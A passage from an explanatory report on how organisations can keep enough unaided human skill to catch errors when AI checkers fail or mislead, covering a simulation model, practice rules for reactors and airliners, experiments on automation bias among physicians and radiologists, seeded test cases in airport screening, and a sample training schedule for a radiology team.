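| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model with invented parameters, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. They describe an interruption after a long period without one, when skill is lowest.

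The weak checker would detect only 44% of errors by itself, so the organisation using it needs skilled staff every day. The strong checker would detect 99.1% by itself, so the staff who work with it add almost nothing while it works. By the time it fails, they are not much better at detecting errors than untrained people, who would detect about 13%.

Buying the strong checker was still a good decision by the organisation's own standard. Over a long period, interruptions included, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. But during interruptions it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. A manager who saw only the overall average would have no reason to suspect a problem.

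Uptime can mislead in a similar way, because it doesn't show how long failures last. Two checkers may both work 80% of the time, one with brief, random failures and the other with rare failures that last for months. When failures are long, unaided skill is worth more during a failure, because the checker will probably still be down when new training takes effect. Skill is worth less while the checker works, since the next failure is probably far off. An organisation facing long failures therefore has more reason to let skill decline while the checker works and rebuild it quickly after a failure begins.

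### Applying the model to interpretation

d′ is harder to measure when results must be interpreted, because computing a hit rate requires knowing which cases were faulty. A hospital can wait until it knows which women developed cancer, then have its radiologists read those women's old mammograms, mixed with those of healthy women, without the software. The town council can't run a similar test on the advice to close its fire station. d′ also covers only yes-or-no questions, so it leaves out much of the child-protection caseworker's job, such as weighing the harm of a needless visit against the harm of leaving a child in danger.

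The model also assumes that people combine their own evidence with the checker's perfectly, so a person and an AI system together would always do at least as well as the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two, though not where people were better at the task than the AI. If skill helps people use an AI's result, and not only work without it, a better AI system might make skill more valuable rather than less.

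Gan and Gan accept that this can happen and suggest that an organisation test for it by measuring people's d′ with and without the AI. If the AI raises d′ more for skilled people than for unskilled ones, the case for letting skill decline may not hold.

An AI system whose results need interpreting can also fail without anyone noticing, whereas the staff in the model know when their checker has stopped working. Gan and Gan recommend scoring the AI on fresh cases from time to time, so that a fall in its d′ reveals the failure. That works for forecasts of tomorrow's electricity demand, but for estimates of five-year cancer risk it would reveal the failure years late. People who interpret such results need their skill during normal operation, so an organisation that maintains it only for emergencies will probably keep too little.

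### The reserve needed until training helps

One part of the model carries over more easily, because it requires only a minimum level of skill, a rate of loss and a training delay. Suppose an organisation needs skill of at least K* to meet its target without the AI. A share q of its skill survives each period, and training that begins when the AI fails first helps L periods later. The organisation must make one decision immediately and L − 1 more before help arrives. By the last of these, its starting skill K has shrunk to K × q^(L−1), which must still be at least K*. So it needs

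K ≥ K* / q^(L−1).

If skill falls by 10% per period, the delay is four periods and the required level is 1, an organisation that starts at 1 falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729. To meet the requirement, it needs to start at 1/0.729 = 1.372. With a delay of eight periods, it would need to start at 2.09.

The simulated organisations lose skill faster, at 15% per period. With that loss and a four-period delay, an organisation that detected 50% of errors when its checker failed would be detecting about 38% by the fourth decision. To stay at 50% throughout, it would have to start at about 66%. (The simulation itself assumes that training helps after one period, which is generous for most professions.)

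Training already under way reduces the reserve needed. In the example with a requirement of 1, a starting skill of 1.15 is enough if trainees who add 0.2 are due to qualify one period after the failure. The formula assumes that people gain no skill from doing the work by hand during the failure. That is probably too pessimistic, since the work gives them the practice they lacked, though it may come too late for the first decisions.

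Few organisations could fill in the formula today, because they don't know how fast their staff lose skill. They could find out by repeatedly testing the same people without the AI, using seeded cases if real errors are rare, but a small test could easily miss the loss. Without practice, staff at the organisation with the middling checker would lose about 0.37 from their squared d′ of 2.71 in one period. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases has a standard error of about 0.8 on that scale, so detecting the loss would take a much larger test or a much longer wait. The calculation should also include staff turnover, because the organisation loses an expert's skill when she leaves.

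### Getting by with less skill

Besides keeping more skill, an organisation can prepare for a failure by buying a second source of evidence. To detect 90% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate without any checker, staff would need a skill of 8.31, more than three times what the organisation with the middling checker has. A backup as good as the weak checker would reduce this to 6.06. The backup helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the main checker or make the same mistakes, which it might if both rely on the same faulty reference data.

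An organization may not need to keep any unaided skill if it can delay decisions or suspend the service when its AI fails. A software company, for example, can often postpone a release until its checker is working again, or suspend the affected service. An emergency department can't postpone reading a scan for a brain bleed, so it needs staff who can read one without AI.

Staff can also catch more errors without extra skill by rejecting more cases. If the organisation with the strong checker accepted a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, it would detect 50.6% of errors when the checker first failed, up from 21.5%. It would also hold up 200 of every 1,000 sound changes instead of 50. That may be tolerable for software during a short failure, but a child-protection office would make four times as many needless visits to families.

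### Why organisations keep less than others want

A firm that bears only part of the harm from errors has less reason to pay for practice. In the simulation, a firm that has the middling checker and bears only 30% of the harm keeps a skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and the firm detects 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails. Stronger liability could make such a firm keep more skill.

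A firm that bears all the harm from AI failures can still fall short of a minimum standard for operators' skill. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year, and extra skill would prevent $1 million of harm in that failure. The skill is worth $10,000 a year on average, so a firm minimising its expected costs won't spend $15,000 a year on it. A standard that requires a certain detection rate during any failure could still require that spending, because it applies however unlikely the failure is.

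Gan and Gan use their simulation to calculate the cost of such a standard, which requires staff to always have enough skill to detect at least half of the errors if the checker fails. For organisations that bear all of the harm, the standard adds nothing to costs with the weak or middling checker, because they already keep enough skill. With the strong checker, it adds about 15%, but total costs are still much the lowest of the three.

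In the model, this extra 15% is worth less than it costs, so a regulator needs another reason to require it. Gan and Gan point out that organisations rarely know the chance of a rare failure. If the chance were really 5% rather than 1%, the extra skill would be worth $50,000 a year and the firm should have bought it. Errors may also be more common during failures, for instance when one change to a system both disables the checker and introduces bugs. These are good reasons for a standard where failures are rare and disastrous, but much weaker ones where failures happen often enough for a firm to learn what they cost.

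### Practice rules for reactors and airliners

Regulators already set minimum amounts of practice in nuclear power and aviation. *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires a licensed operator at a power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under the direction of a licensed colleague, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to the job.

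Operators must also pass an operating test every year. They practise some events annually, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, such as a malfunction in an automatic control system. They can do much of this on a simulator. Shifts keep operators familiar with the plant, but they may spend most of a shift monitoring normal operation, so the tests and exercises give them practice that shifts don't, such as responding to a loss of coolant.

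The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has dropped the fixed number of shifts for newer kinds of reactor. It issued separate rules for them in March 2026 (Marshall and Camacho, *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors*, 2026). Under eCFR's *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program*, each plant designs its own NRC-approved programme for keeping operators proficient and restoring proficiency after a lapse. Operators take an examination at least every 24 months. A plant could use this freedom to base practice on how fast its operators lose skill, which would be close to what Gan and Gan want, or to argue for fewer hours. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists the older rules among the regulations under revision, though the quarterly shifts were still in force in August 2026.

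The rule for airline pilots is simpler. Under eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, they must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, and an approved simulator counts. FLYING's *Comparing Currency* explains that pilots who lapse can requalify only under an examiner's supervision and must handle an engine failure during takeoff. But three landings do little to maintain the skill of navigating without the flight computer, which the Boeing 747 pilots found so hard in the simulator.

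In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. It had no way of knowing whether they did, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but nobody had checked this figure across the industry. Only two of the nine randomly chosen airlines the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

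Asking pilots how often they flew by hand would not have shown how well they could do it. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When the pilots had to fly on basic instruments, their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the FAA's standard of 4. The official tests could also fail to detect this weakness, because they allowed pilots to use automation. One pilot who conducted the tests for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can".

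The Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough practice flying by hand. The FAA agreed and pointed to a new rule that would require airlines, by 2019, to train and test pilots on flying arrivals and departures manually. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew this would be enough, and left the recommendation open.

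## Training and practice for interpreting

For people who interpret AI results, practising the task alone isn't enough. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a rating they believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

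### Five things to learn

The table lists what an operator needs to learn in order to interpret results, with an exercise for each.

| What to learn | Exercise | Sign that she has learned it |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself | Judge old cases without the AI, then see how they turned out | A higher d′ without the AI |
| Base rates and probabilities | Work out how many flags would be right in two different clinics | She trusts a flag less where the disease is rarer |
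| Where this tool fails | Judge cases that include the tool's typical mistakes | She overrides it on those cases and not on others |
| What evidence it shares with her | List what she relied on, then mark what the AI also had | Agreement reassures her less when they share more |
| When to refuse to decide | Judge a set in which the file can't settle some cases | She refers those cases and decides the rest |

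Base rates are easiest to teach with counts of people. A trainee who works through the numbers for 1,000 women from a screening programme and 1,000 from a specialist clinic can see why the same flag is much more likely to be right in the clinic.

To practice recognizing when she and the AI rely on the same evidence, a caseworker could write down five facts that worry her about a family. Her trainer then tells her that the AI had four of them, and that the fifth is something the mother said on the phone. A high score from the AI would therefore add little to her case, because she has already counted those four facts.

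Trainees won't learn to withhold judgment if every exercise has an answer. A trainer could give 1 point for a right decision, take away 3 for a wrong one, and give 0 for referring the case to a colleague. Someone whose chance of being right is *p* can then expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points from deciding, which is positive only if *p* is above 75%. The penalties should match the job, so where delay is dangerous, as on a child-protection hotline, referring a case should lose points too.

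### A 20-hour course for physicians

Employers often teach staff about AI in general, which may be enough to meet the EU requirement to support AI literacy. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

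Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

| | Sound advice | Faulty advice in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
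| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the recommendations were faulty, so the average loss on a faulty case would be about 28 points if the other cases were unaffected. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so those who did may have lost more.

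The course clearly didn't fully protect these physicians from bad advice. But the trial can't show whether it helped, because everyone had taken it, and untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may exist because sound advice helped one group. If these physicians would have scored 78% alone, sound advice raised scores by 7 points and faulty advice lowered them by only 5. An employer should still not accept a certificate from such a course as proof that someone can interpret AI results. Giving that person some wrong advice and seeing what they do is a much better test.

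A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's accuracy, which the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The display is useful, but physicians may not learn anything from it that lasts once it is removed. If the three models share the mistake in a recommendation, the light will be green even though the advice is wrong.

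### Practice with an aid that fails

People seem to learn more from seeing a system fail than from being warned that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students ran a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, and for half of them it also missed two of ten faults during training.

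In the test that followed, the aid detected nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% also overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid next missed a fault, 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others overlooked it, presumably because the warned students had learned from the first miss what the others had learned in training.

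At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Students had learned from the training to watch for missing alarms, but not to doubt a diagnosis. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had practised with wrong diagnoses verified later ones more carefully but were no more alert to missing alarms. Training for a mammography tool should therefore include both cancers the tool fails to mark and harmless spots it marks.

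*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger version with 88 students. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed it, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one wrong diagnosis at the start. Five of these 11 students had looked up every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but four of the five had hardly taken in what they saw. Telling operators to open the evidence won't help much if they hardly take it in.

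The students took these tests within hours of seeing the failures, so the results don't show whether the effect would last a month. They could also check each diagnosis against the spacecraft's instrument readings. An operator who has to interpret a result has no such readings, and practice with failures might make her more suspicious of every result without making her better at telling which ones are wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, concludes that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias. Training may be unable to eliminate the bias, but a reduction from 9 students to 2 is still well worthwhile.

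### Teaching where one tool goes wrong

Operators would benefit from knowing which results to suspect. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) generated lessons on this automatically. Online participants judged whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light, with an AI system's help. The researchers had first recorded how 25 people did the task with and without the AI. An algorithm then found groups of similar photographs where people should have relied on the AI more or less than they did, and a language model described each group in words, such as uncongested highways at night.

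Each lesson starts with one photograph from such a group. The learner sees the AI's answer, gives her own, and finds out whether each answer was right. She then sees a description of the whole group, more photographs from it, and how often people and the AI get them right. At the end, she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

| | Accuracy on road photographs |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
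| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| People with AI, simpler lessons | 80.4% |
| People with AI, full lessons | 82.6% |

Even people who got no lessons had seen a card showing the AI's accuracy on different kinds of photograph, so people learned something from the lessons that wasn't on the card, though it's less clear what. The simpler lessons offered practice and feedback on groups that another algorithm had chosen, but no descriptions. The 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of lesson could easily be chance, so much of the benefit may come from practising with the tool and getting feedback.

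On multiple-choice exam questions, people using AI scored about 75% with or without the lessons, compared with 53% for people working alone. The language model's explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, which Mozannar and colleagues think already showed people when to be careful.

A hospital could build such lessons from past mammograms if it has recorded what its radiologists decided with and without the tool. It would have to rebuild the lessons when an update changes the kinds of mistakes the tool makes.

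Operators might also learn a tool's weaknesses by seeing how their cases turn out, but this is difficult. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had 105 physicians decide whether to give a drug to each of 60 imaginary patients. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not very sensitive. The labels were worthless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians found out after every decision whether the patient had recovered, but they generally kept trusting the labels. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and physicians did not notice that either.

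The labels can seem accurate because physicians act on them. Suppose a physician treats 20 of the 30 "high" patients and 10 of the 30 "low" ones. On average, she will see 16 recoveries in the first group and 11 in the second, so the AI looks right. But if she compares only the patients she treated, she will see that 14 of 20 recovered in the "high" group and 7 of 10 in the "low" group, so the drug works equally well in both. Few people make this comparison in their heads, so somebody should keep count for them.

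More direct feedback may work better. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an AI system reviewed clinicians' work during real visits and raised a red alert when it detected a serious problem. Among clinicians who saw these alerts, the share of visits in which the system's first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study. It stayed at 45% to 50% among clinicians who didn't see them. The clinicians who saw the alerts had evidently learned to avoid what triggered them. That is good if the alerts were sound, but the AI also did the scoring, so the share could have fallen in the same way if clinicians had learned the AI's mistakes (mis-skilling).

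### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airport security officers search X-ray images of luggage for weapons and bombs that they almost never see. People are more likely to overlook something rare, even when looking for it is their job. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, which inserts images of fake threats into the X-rays so that officers have more to find. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* concludes that rarity could also be an important reason why radiologists miss cancers in breast screening.

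*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how threat image projection works. The machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, she examines the bag again without the added image, since it could still contain a real weapon. If it hadn't, staff inspect the bag. The system records every hit and miss and scores the officer by the share of added images she detects. EU rules require extra training for officers who score below a minimum.

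Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these events from 728 officers at one European airport. They compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers detected 79% of these items on average. An officer whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise an average officer's detection rate from 79% to about 85%. The scores therefore reflect some real detection ability, but officers detected a larger share of the added images than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that an officer would find 90% of real weapons.

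The same method could test people who review AI results. A child-protection office could add old cases with badly wrong scores to a caseworker's list, see whether she follows the score, and tell her immediately afterwards. The software would have to block any home visit she ordered for a test case.

She would need to see many such cases before her score meant much. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them and not luck. If one set of cases has reliability *r*, a set *k* times as long has reliability

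*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

At the airport, about 100 events per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which Buser and colleagues consider enough for a first impression. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, which took 159 to 324 events. A caseworker who handles 1,200 calls in six months would see only 36 seeded cases at a rate of 3%. If caseworkers differed as much as the officers did, her score would have a reliability of about 0.46, so more than half of the variation in caseworkers' scores would be due to luck. The office could use these cases to teach or to track the whole team's performance, but not to decide whom to retrain.

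Seeded cases can also look different from real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers judged that 34% of projected images contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images where the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those where it was in a bag. Officers might learn to spot the fakes, which would raise their scores without improving security. For AI review, the system's real mistakes make better seeded cases than invented ones, but they are still a biased sample because an office mostly learns the truth about families it decided to visit.

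The answer key may also be wrong, and an office that relies on a faulty key could easily retrain the wrong people. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) rescored 51 people's work on medical images against the judgement of independent radiologists. Five of the 27 images that people had judged with AI had the wrong answer on record. Correcting those answers reclassified 101 cases of apparent overreliance as good decisions, and 51 apparently good decisions as overreliance.

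Finally, a person can find more seeded cases just by raising more alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) asked volunteers to search for simulated tumours, which were present in 4% of images. Either two people viewed each image, or one person did and used the time saved to view seeded images with feedback, which raised the share of images with a tumour to 44%. With more realistic tumours, seeding increased both hits and false alarms, but the study found no convincing evidence that it improved d′, a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe advise against trying this in clinics. They also cite two studies of professionals, one with baggage screeners and one with people who examine cells for cervical cancer, in which short bursts of practice with many targets did improve d′. However, the effect can fade within a few dozen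 images.

### Four ways to keep unaided skill

Once an organisation has decided how much unaided skill to keep in reserve, it can maintain that skill with AI-free sessions, a first reading before the AI's result appears, simulation or rotation. The evidence for all four is mostly indirect or short-term.

AI-free sessions are the simplest form of practice. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI saved about 0.92 readings per woman. A hospital that screens 1,000 women a week and reads a tenth of their mammograms without AI would need 92 extra readings a week, or just under two hours of work at 72 seconds each. These sessions may also miss some cancers, since radiologists with AI found more cancers at screening. It is uncertain whether the sessions preserve skill, because the Polish endoscopists did worse on their days without AI, though busier clinics may explain this.

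Patients still benefit from the AI if radiologists read each mammogram before seeing its result. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 experiment that shows the harm this order could prevent. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that they examined the images less. If a radiologist has already searched the image, the lack of an AI mark can't lead her to skip part of it, although she may search less carefully if she knows that the AI's result is coming. The extra work is a second look at each case where she and the AI disagree. Reading first doesn't stop people from giving up correct answers afterwards, as the physicians with dermatology questions did, and the experiment didn't measure skill years later.

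Simulation lets a trainer choose rare cases and reveal the correct answer immediately, with no patient at risk. A hospital can do this with old mammograms, and 100 of them take about two hours. The time is best spent on confusing cases, like the instrument failures that gave the Boeing 747 pilots trouble. Trainee surgeons who practised with AI guidance kept their gains when it was switched off, but that was a short-term result. People may also try harder when they know they are being tested.

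Rotation takes few extra hours, but it requires a workplace where people still work without AI. Moving radiologists between high-scoring and low-scoring mammograms wouldn't be enough, because both groups come with AI scores. A long spell without AI might work better than scattered days. That would fit the results from Norway and Poland, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

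### A schedule for one team

Suppose four radiologists screen 1,000 women a week with an AI system like the Swedish one. The hours in this table are estimates for each radiologist's first year.

| Activity | When | Hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 100 old mammograms without AI | Before the tool arrives, and a year later | 4 | A loss of skill can't be measured without a baseline, as the Boeing study shows |
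| Practise on the tool's typical mistakes | Before first use, and after each major update | 2 | Bahner and colleagues, Reichenbach and colleagues and Mozannar and colleagues found benefits within hours, but not among professionals |
| Exercises on base rates, shared evidence and refusing | First week | 1 | Radiologists in an experiment neglected shared evidence, but these exercises are untested |
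| Read first, then see the AI's result | One hour a week | 7.5 | AuntMinnie reports the harm this might prevent; the long-term effect is unknown |
| Read 25 difficult old cases with feedback | Monthly | 6 | Target-rich practice improved d′ in two studies that Chen and Howe cite, but only briefly |
| Review tallies of accepted and overruled results | Every three months | 4 | Physicians failed to learn from single outcomes in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues |

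The weekly hour of reading first adds only about ten minutes of work, because the radiologists would read those mammograms anyway. The full schedule takes 24.5 hours per radiologist, or 98 for the team. At the Swedish trial's rates, AI would save the team about 920 hours a year, so the schedule would use roughly a tenth of that time.

The daily list has no seeded cases because Chen and Howe found no clear gain from them. The hospital could add them if it needed a closer measure of performance and was willing to record false alarms too. At 3% of readings, each radiologist would see about 200 seeded cases in six months, so volume wouldn't be an obstacle.

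The yearly test is too small to judge individuals. If 40 of the 100 mammograms show cancer, a radiologist who finds 75% of cancers on average could score from about 62% to 88% by chance. The team's combined result is about twice as precise. If the combined result falls, the hospital could have everyone read without AI for a few weeks and then test them again on new cases. A quick recovery would suggest that the radiologists had stopped looking as hard, and the hospital could add more unaided sessions. If the result stays low, they probably need teaching as well.
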